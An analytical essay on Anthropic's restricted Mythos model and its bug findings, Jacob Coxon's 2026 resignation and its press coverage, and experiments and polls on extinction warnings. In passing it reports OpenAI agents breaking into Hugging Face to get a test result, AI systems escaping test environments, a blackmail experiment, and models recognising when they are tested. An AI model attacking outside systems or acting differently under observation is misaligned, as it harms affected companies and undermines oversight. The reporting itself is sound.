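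Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were real, which was by then 91.4%. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. His suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is wrong, because fixing a bug can take weeks, while dismissing a report can take an afternoon. The withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, so if maintainers accepted all the rest, Anthropic's figure would look about right. But 2,096 findings sent to maintainers were still waiting for a fix, and a small batch can turn out badly, as the five findings in curl did.

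The ledger also didn't match Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 421 fixed findings, more than twice as many. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached the ledger, because people have to check each one first. Anthropic had admitted in May that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. The backlog is partly Anthropic's doing, but it also supports the company's warning. If one restricted model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, an attacker with a similar model would have many unfixed flaws to exploit.

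Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 126 published CVEs from Glasswing in the first half of the year and confirmed that attackers had used one of them. Attackers had used 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same share as for flaws in general. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* concluded that the threat level had not changed. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most AI-assisted attacks in those months added AI to existing methods.

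These figures are fair evidence against predictions that the internet would collapse in the spring. But they are a poor test of Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic had given the model only to defenders and had delayed publishing the flaws. We would expect a low rate of attacks whether the danger was small or the precaution worked. In July, after the period these figures cover, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which showed that the danger isn't limited to simulated networks.

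Stenberg had spent years complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that the reports had turned into "high quality chaos" from around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. AI had become good at finding flaws, as Anthropic claimed, but other developers' tools were already finding them.

### Did the warning pay?

The announcement attracted attention. Stenberg, who didn't admire it, thought "the whole world seemed to lose its marbles". If Schneier is right that the press turned Anthropic's claims into common wisdom, the company also gained a reputation for having the best model for security work, and that reputation lasted longer than the weeks when it was clearly true.

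It is harder to tell whether the attention made money. Anthropic gave up whatever a general release would have earned, plus the cost of the free credits, which was presumably less than their $100 million list price because that price includes a profit. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up less, since it couldn't have served everyone anyway. But the danger also helped it sell Claude Security, a tool released in the spring that scans a business's code and proposes fixes. Anthropic reported that in the tool's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Claude Security is the strongest support for Altman's joke about the bomb shelter. The tool may be excellent, but a business that has just read about Mythos is also more likely to want it.

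Olson noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Naureckas writes that the company hopes to raise $1 trillion, but a company going public normally sells only a small part of itself, so that figure looks more like a guess at the whole company's value. Investors could read the Mythos announcement as proof of a technical lead, but they could also see a company whose best product was too risky to sell widely.

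Even detailed sales figures wouldn't separate these effects. Anthropic announced the ability and the danger together, sometimes in the same sentence, so a customer who signed up the next week may have been impressed by the ability and indifferent to the warning. Anthropic also released other models that spring, and businesses were buying AI for many reasons other than security. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which AISI found to be about as good at hacking. If OpenAI had launched it without any warning, a researcher could compare how much press and business each model attracted, but the companies differ in so many other ways that the result would be suggestive at best.

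Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that governments and organisations around the world raised alarms after the announcement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an essay arguing that executives' talk of danger helps to hold off regulation. The announcement doesn't fit that theory well, since Anthropic offered to help officials assess the risks and had already been talking to the US government about the model. But Anthropic also used the danger to argue that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is a convenient conclusion for an American AI company, whether or not it is correct.

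### What would show intent

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published record whether it restricted Mythos in order to promote it. Documents from before 7 April could show whether it did. Messages in which staff proposed withholding the model to get press coverage, or a sales plan written before anyone had tested the model's hacking skills, would support the critics. Records of safety staff recommending the restriction while sales staff argued for a normal launch would support Anthropic. No such documents have come out so far.

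The company's later conduct is weaker evidence, but it mostly suggests that Anthropic was sincere. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated that the model's ability to build complete attacks was a main reason for the limited release. A company can repeat a cover story, so it is more telling that Anthropic was still withholding the model after AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as capable. By then the restriction brought less prestige and still cost sales. Anthropic said at the time that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. In October it opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, roughly the gradual opening it had described in April.

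A company can fear its model and still make a video about the danger for publicity. The omission about the FFmpeg flaw is a small sign that whoever wrote the announcement chose a more impressive version over a more accurate one.

Tests by AISI and evidence from Mozilla contradict the simplest version of the marketing claim, that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the danger to sell its product. The evidence does support a narrower version, that Anthropic overstated how severe many of the flaws were, that its lead was brief, and that it gained a great deal of attention from claims reporters could not yet check. Neither its motive nor any financial gain has been proven. None of this bears on the risk of extinction, because Mythos's skill at hacking does not show that an AI would want to harm anyone.

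## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an almost unknown 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, resigned five months after the company announced Mythos and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Within two days, American lawmakers of both parties were responding to him, and critics were calling his warning baseless, staged or good for business.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

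After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, news came out about other websites the agents had disrupted or tried to disrupt. Until then, reporters writing about AI that acts against its makers' wishes had relied mostly on arguments, or on experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test, which used a fictional company and fictional emails. The Hugging Face attack affected a real company, and in a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) calls it a "tangible example" of AI doing things that would be crimes if a human were involved. The example is limited, though, because the agents were trying to get a result in a test and their target was a website.

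Some newsrooms did not immediately see how important the story was. Brett Neely, who edits NPR's AI coverage, said in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* that his team took a few days to respond in a way he felt good about, partly because the information came out "in dribs and drabs". Much of it came from OpenAI. The journalist Garrison Lovely suggests in his newsletter, Obsolete, that OpenAI was fairly open about the attack because hiding it would have turned its employees against it. If his guess is right, reporters owed some of what they learned to unease among OpenAI's staff.

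That same month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had far less effect than Coxon's post.

### The evening of 8 September

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. (Fortune's first story, by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrongly says Monday.) The Wall Street Journal had the news first, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he gave the paper an exclusive before he posted. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter piece that sees the timing as suspicious, says that the Journal's article went up at 7:46 pm Eastern time and Coxon's thread at 8:04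 pm, because the paper had accidentally published a few minutes early. Labs often brief chosen reporters in advance, as Coxon did here.

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

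The rest of the thread is more measured than the famous sentence. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian news report, translates most of it. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were caught in a race because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company should not be taking such a gamble. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements easier to reach. Preventing a global race, he wrote, might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

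Evan Hubinger replied at 9:27 pm. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems' goals match what people intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, whose account Benton called "broadly accurate".

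ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for people in public relations, judges that these colleagues were a bigger problem for Anthropic than Coxon was. This seems right, because a company can question how much a former employee knew but can hardly do that with the head of its own alignment team. Anthropic didn't respond to HuffPost's request for comment. A spokesperson later said the company had long been transparent about the benefits and risks of AI.

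### How far the post spread

Published view counts run from 76 million to more than 170 million. They don't contradict one another, because the number kept rising:

- nearly 76 million overnight, in ContentGrip's account
- more than 90 million in under 24 hours, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*
- more than 115 million on Wednesday 9 September, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026)
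- more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon, when Forlini was writing
- more than 170 million by 25 September, in RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026)

The last figure is the best one for the post as a whole. It counts views, and one person can view the post several times. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts on X", which is a mistake because nobody outside X knows how many people saw the post.

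Even so, the gap in views between Coxon's warning and earlier ones is very large. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which mentioned "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days.

On Wednesday Coxon gave interviews to Axios, Wired and Time, and to Bret Baier on Fox News. Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight that evening. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's non-criticism agreement, gave a similar message on Joe Rogan's podcast. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would pursue a law to pause advanced AI, and invited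 senators to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton and two other speakers who worry about AI.

Coxon told Wired that his post drew wide attention when similar ones hadn't because of its timing, pointing to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. Lichtenberg agrees about the timing but mostly credits the public's turn against data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no such anger to help his warning gain attention.

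Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep coming across it. True claims can set off cascades as easily as false ones. On this account, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton. The two explanations are compatible, since a worried public would make a cascade easier to start. But both were written after the event and could just as easily have been written about another post.

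### What the stories called him

Some of the first reports were careful. Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, attributed concerns about the technology's "potential to elude human control" to Coxon and others in and outside the industry. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) opened with a sentence about the companies' pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity", and a reader can't tell whether those are Coxon's words or the paper's own view.

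According to the headline on Forlini's commentary, Coxon "claims AI could kill us all by 2030", but his sentence was about what the people building AI believe. The difference is useful to reporters because they can check a claim about beliefs by asking the people concerned, which wouldn't confirm the prediction itself. Hubinger had partly confirmed Coxon's claim within an hour and a half.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. In the article, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. When Wired asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." A whistleblower normally reveals wrongdoing, and Coxon said he was revealing no secrets. The word made him sound like a witness to wrongdoing and easier to criticize.

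### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

Forlini took that demand from a reality television star. She complained that Coxon offered no emails, no screenshots and no example of executives ignoring a warning sign. He hadn't named a project that should be shut down, a leader who should resign or a law that should pass. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because it was all about broad ideas.

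Krietzberg is right, and Coxon more or less agreed with him. But Forlini asks for two things, proof of misconduct and a proposal for what to do. The complaint about the missing proposal is only partly fair, because Coxon's thread did mention agreements between labs to slow down and a temporary ban on more capable models. These are thin policy proposals, but they go somewhat further than telling people to be afraid.

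Asking for documents also means assuming that the danger would show up as a broken rule, but Coxon complained that the companies were doing what they had openly said they would do. Internal emails might have shown that executives were more frightened than they admit, which would be news, but not whether superintelligence would kill anyone. Forlini still thought that Coxon had given other researchers an opening to speak and that insiders' voices were needed, and she distanced herself from critics who said he had done more harm than good.

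Her article is slight evidence against the idea that coverage offered only two opinions. In two days Fortune published a news report, the Associated Press story, Lichtenberg's explanation of the timing and Forlini's mixed verdict. None of the four presents the warning as proven or ridiculous.

### Wide-eyed interviewers

The British magazine Prospect criticised the insiders' interviewers more than Coxon. On Newsnight, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, and when he called it "not unreasonable", she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The magazine complains of "remarkably" little interest in where such claims come from. It quotes Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, on how the news decided who counted as an expert. Bender argues that people in the industry were too readily believed, whether they were enthusiasts or doomers, while other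 critics were ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

In the Newsnight exchange, for example, Derbyshire could have asked Hinton the obvious question of what the 10% was based on. Hinton was also a poor choice for a second opinion on Hubinger's view, because by Lichtenberg's account he already put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Prospect is less fair when it calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". The description may fit Coxon, but Hubinger runs the team whose job is to work on the problem he was describing.

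The technology writer Karl Bode was much angrier. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that the press had spent weeks falsely telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He mocked Coxon's four months at Anthropic as barely long enough to learn the lunch menu, and attacked The New York Times for presenting him to listeners as a brave rebel whose act would "change everything".

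Bode has a point about the Times, because those terms were an odd way to describe a resignation that revealed no secrets. But much of his attack is on things Coxon didn't say. He describes Coxon's main concern as software that has become sentient and escaped human control. Coxon warned about very capable systems that nobody can control, and his warning doesn't depend on their being conscious. Bode also counts only Coxon's four months at Anthropic and leaves out his years at OpenAI, where he had worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo.

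Bode also thought that journalists should have asked Coxon whom he voted for. By then Coxon had told Fox News that Donald Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China, and that he agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Coxon is British, so he may well have been unable to vote in US elections. But an interviewer could reasonably have asked why he found doomsday scenarios about climate overplayed and those about AI convincing, and his answer might have shown something about how he weighs evidence.

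### The harms already here, again

Prospect also repeats the distraction argument that critics made against the pause letter. Its list of present dangers includes theft of intellectual property, lost jobs, energy-hungry data centres and the power that infatuation with AI gives one industry. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said that if regulations address "a future fantasy", people lose sight of where the real power lies. Bode thinks tech companies welcome the distraction because doomsday talk distances executives from their own bad choices.

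The events of September don't fit the distraction critics' argument very well. The public was already angry about electricity bills and data centres, and if Lichtenberg is right, that anger helped Coxon's warning to spread. Alex Kantrowitz, in Big Technology, expected the warning to add to the anger in turn and lead to pauses in building data centres. For a few weeks at least, fear of extinction and anger about electricity seem to have pushed in the same direction. That doesn't help a writer whose book was scraped without permission, and the critics may still be right about harms that have no such popular movement behind them.

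The two subjects can hurt each other in another way. Bode accuses Trump of deliberately mixing up exaggerated talk of doomsday with valid concerns about pollution, labour and other issues so that he can dismiss them all at once. If that works, people with complaints about present harms have a reason to care how well the extinction argument is made, even if they don't believe it.

### Can a resignation be an advertisement?

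Coxon had already denied that warnings about AI are marketing. Serazio replied in October that the denial settles little, because a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He argues that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin, but accepts that the insiders are sincere.

The charge of hype fails for Coxon if it is about his intentions. He criticized both of his employers by name and left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of its shares. The intentions of people who stay are harder to judge. Hubinger presumably has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, with a valuation of about $2 trillion under discussion. But he had just told potential investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it was racing to build.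 That would be an odd way to promote a share sale, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at Anthropic asked him to say it.

A subtler version of the claim is that Anthropic could benefit from tolerating Hubinger's remarks, even if it didn't plan them. It describes itself as a safety company, and letting staff say frightening things in public makes a company look honest. ContentGrip argues the opposite, that when a company's pitch to investors includes safety, a public disagreement about safety is a business problem. Both readings are plausible, and Anthropic's bland reply is consistent with either.

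Kantrowitz replies that warnings which invite hearings and pauses make poor marketing. If this was an attempt at marketing, he wrote, it was "a massive failure". His argument is more convincing about pauses than about investors. Serazio points out that the 2023 pause letter contained much the same warning as Coxon's, and that hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI afterwards. The letter evidently didn't scare investors away, but this doesn't show that it attracted any, since they could also look at the products. The share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic when they go public would be better evidence, but only if the effect of the warnings could be separated from everything else that affects a share price.

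### The publicity firm

Suspicion that somebody had organised the resignation began on 9 September with a thread by Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) took it up the next day. Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, all well-known campaigners on AI risk, had reposted Coxon within the first 15 minutes. The fourteenth person to repost him worked for Coefficient Giving, a Dustin Moskovitz foundation and the largest donor to the Tarbell journalism fellowships. Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz foundation.

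According to Amuse on X, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a related argument on his podcast. Starting from the Journal's advance briefing, he argued that the message had reached the public through an existing network of advocates. This is believable, since Coxon moved in those circles and later admitted to getting about ten people into a group chat to help the post along. Lovely replies that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have a better image. That rules out the idea that organisers manufactured the whole response, but they could still have played a smaller role, since a few prominent reposts in the first minutes may be what starts a cascade.

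The more specific claim, about a publicity firm, comes from Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics. On 24 September it reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon on his media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the report was based on two people familiar with the matter and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview. Pirate Wires announced the story in a post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The post also claims, citing a single source, that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of MIRI that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. RedState repeated that claim the next day as fact, without mentioning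 the source.

The report was awkward for Coxon because he had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. He told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, and said the group chat came afterwards. Neither he nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions.

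The answer to the Post covers only the period before the announcement, so an email from the following day doesn't contradict it. The answer to Baier was broader, and it was at best incomplete if the firm was already booking his interviews that day. Only the claim about Soares would show that DEY. knew beforehand, and it rests on one anonymous person. Even if true, it would not be very sinister, because Soares had a book to promote and the firm worked with his institute.

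Other retellings left Timnit Gebru out of the firm's client list. RedState names Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI and several liberal foundations. Asianet Newsable, which also relies on Pirate Wires, adds Gebru, one of the four researchers who accused the pause letter of "fearmongering". A firm that represents both Yudkowsky and Gebru may lean towards critics of the AI industry, but not all its clients believe AI could cause human extinction.

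Asianet Newsable notes that none of this shows that Coxon's warnings were fabricated, but it does bear on his candour and the journalists'. DEY.'s job was to contact newsrooms, so any producer it contacted knew that a publicist was involved and could have told the audience. Readers had good reason to want to know, because the other side was also running campaigns. In May Lorenz had reported for Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread a message about the threat from Chinese AI. The group behind the message is the sister organisation of a political committee to which OpenAI's president is a major donor.

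### NPR after the storm

By October, Neely said, the resignation had changed the pace of NPR's coverage more than its method. Audiences and programmes wanted more stories on the subject. In the week after the story broke, he edited a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity, which tried to separate hyperbole from what ought to concern people. He also wanted his reporters to keep covering harms that are happening now, not only the question of whether somebody is building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

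He singled out a report by Huo Jingnan, a reporter on his team. After the resignation, Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking about letting outside evaluators examine their products before release, and Huo looked into who these evaluators are. The evaluators said they don't get enough time with the models, and the researchers Huo interviewed agreed that test results do a poor job of predicting how a model will behave once people are using it. The report shows that a newsroom can check the labs' reassuring promise with the people who would have to carry it out, without taking a position on the risk of extinction.

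Neely's host, Joel Rose, also asked him about money. NPR had announced a grant from the Tarbell Center that week to support its AI coverage. Neely said that NPR insists on full editorial independence and doesn't show funders its work. NPR told listeners about the grant while discussing the journalism it would pay for, whereas NBC had added its note about Tarbell only after OpenAI complained. Rose also asked whether Neely ever looked at his list of stories and thought his team had become the "doomer desk". Neely laughed and said that the disruption was already visible while the benefits were still "a little bit theoretical".

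### What reporters could have checked

Reporters could find out fairly quickly how much Coxon knew. Townhall repeated a claim that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, based partly on dating a photograph from a conference in July. Coxon told Axios he had been there four months, and RedState, which was no friendlier to him than Townhall, used his figure. More importantly, he worked on pre-training, the part of the work that makes models more capable, so he was well placed to judge whether progress was speeding up. That gave him no special knowledge of whether safety methods would work, and Hubinger was a much better witness on that subject.

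Outsiders could check some of what Coxon said. He told Axios that it was "a daily fact" of working with these systems that they know when they are being tested. Anthropic's blackmail study had recorded Claude doing this, so an interviewer could have cited published evidence instead of relying on his word. His claim that senior people express fear in private was harder to verify, but reporters who cover the labs could have asked their own sources about it.

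The percentage needed closer examination than it got. Coxon gave no number and said "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger estimated a risk of more than 10% over the next ten years, to 2036. Many readers will have combined the two into a 10% chance of dying by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. That isn't Hubinger's estimate either, because he said "more than" 10% and may not think the risk is spread evenly. An interviewer could have asked him what he thought the risk was by 2030.

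The public would have learned more from the answers to other questions than from a second expert's agreement. How much of the 10% depends on somebody building self-improving AI? Would it fall if the labs slowed down, and by how much? What result in his own team's research would make him halve it? The number is a personal judgement, as Kantrowitz says. The answers wouldn't make it a measurement, but they would show whether it rests on reasoning that other people can examine or only on a feeling.

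Axios checked Coxon's financial interest within a day. He told its reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because employees must stay six months before they own any shares. Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of profiting while warning about AI. RedState correctly wrote that he had no financial stake in Anthropic, and added that he still holds shares in OpenAI. Because of those shares, he stands to gain a little from his own warning if talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful, and to lose if it leads to pauses.

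His career may also benefit, as Kantrowitz said of whistleblowers in general. Coxon told Wired that he might become an independent commentator on AI or work for an auditing or transparency body, and he will have more offers now than he had in August.

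## What warnings do to readers: experiments and polls

The view count on Jacob Coxon's post doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Survey experiments can test whether extinction coverage frightens readers and distracts them from the harms AI already causes, as some critics expect.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online in 2024 with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

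Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about harms that are happening now, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

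Participants then rated statements about AI. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

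The table gives the estimated effect of seeing the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
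| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving their answer up one step and the rest not changing theirs. In the third study, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the evidence for a rise was weaker.

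"Significant" here means that chance alone would rarely produce the result, even allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would seem to be confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter standard.

If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, as some critics of the 2023 letters said, the lower three rows should show falls. Only one number is negative, the drop of 0.42 in the second study. It narrowly missed the stricter standard (0.051 against a limit of 0.05), but the better reason to discount it is that the third study asked the same question of more people and found a slight rise. The effects compatible with the third study's published figures range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is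 unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the second study's participants were British, but the third had none, so the experiments can't rule out a real drop in Britain.

Even after reading about extinction, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. Polls have found the same order of concern. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about eroding privacy, 45% about AI replacing jobs and 37% about AI reinforcing social biases. Only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race.

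### How far the result reaches

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The paper's title is blunter. A writer who takes extinction seriously went further in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, saying that the claim that one worry distracts from the other "simply is not true". The writer did have one good argument for trusting the result. Hoes had announced it with a dig at "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against the people whose position it supports.

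The experiments can't support such a broad conclusion. Each participant saw five headlines once, whereas someone who follows the news may see hundreds over a year, along with whole articles, videos and arguments with friends. The effect of a single exposure could build up with repetition or wear off within days. The control group had also lived through the coverage of 2023, so the studies measured only the effect of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of all the earlier coverage. All the participants answered in 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a warning may affect people differently once they can connect it to a real event.

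The experiments are also limited by their questions. Someone rating harms from 1 to 10 can give all of them a 10, so caring more about one doesn't require caring less about another. Lawmakers' time and donors' money are more limited, so spending them on one harm can leave less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted from other harms, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This seems right, since Sarah Myers West's complaint in 2023 was about regulation and enforcement, which no survey of the public can test.

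A shift in attention is also not enough to establish the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, considers whether extinction talk caused each supposed effect and whether that effect would distract anyone. For example, critics say that the warnings feed hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success led people both to invest in AI and to worry about it. Even if the warnings did attract investment, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms as a result. But the paper accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and plays down current harms. An experimenter could test that by adding a sentence to the headlines that dismisses current harms.

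Some campaigners worry instead that extinction warnings don't move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that these warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they want the public to act and have good reason to find out which messages work.

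*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to those who didn't name AI, since a voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a good deal about AI. But the results suggest that fear of extinction is not crowding out many of voters' other concerns.

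### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines warned about but not who gave the warning, so their results can't show whether people are more likely to believe a chief executive, an employee who has just resigned or a professor with no stake in the company.

Researchers could test how the speaker affects belief in a warning by attributing the same risk estimate, Evan Hubinger's, to a different kind of speaker for each group of readers. Half of each group would also read about the speaker's financial interest. If people see such warnings as marketing, learning that the speaker owns shares in an AI company should make them less convinced. But they could also reason that a shareholder might lose money by giving the warning, and believe it more.

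Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI and Kevin Roose's profile of Anthropic differ in too many ways besides access for a comparison to show whether access changes what readers think. Researchers could instead take one profile, remove everything the reporter learned inside the building, and test whether people who read the full version trust the company more than people who read the shortened one. That would still not show whether access had changed what the reporter wrote.

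Polls on trust are only a partial substitute. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had not so much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views.

So a large share of the public shares the executives' stated fear without trusting the executives. But people can distrust the executives without thinking their warnings are insincere. Nate Soares, who thinks the labs are on course to kill everyone, and Paris Marx, who thinks they are selling a story, could both answer "none at all". YouGov got somewhat closer to measuring views on sincerity when it used an AI interviewer to ask people open questions about AI. Corporate responsibility, a topic that included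 developers' intentions and profit motives, came up in 32% of people's answers. But someone who complains about a company's profit motive may be thinking of its warnings, its prices or its use of their data, so the figure doesn't show how many people think the warnings are a sales pitch.

### Why the polls disagree

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans worried about AI ending humanity ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions.

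| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | How big the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
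| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

People can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely, as when they buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. That may explain why the voters' poll, which asked about likelihood, has the lowest figure. Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with, because saying a system "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying it "will cause" the end of the human race.

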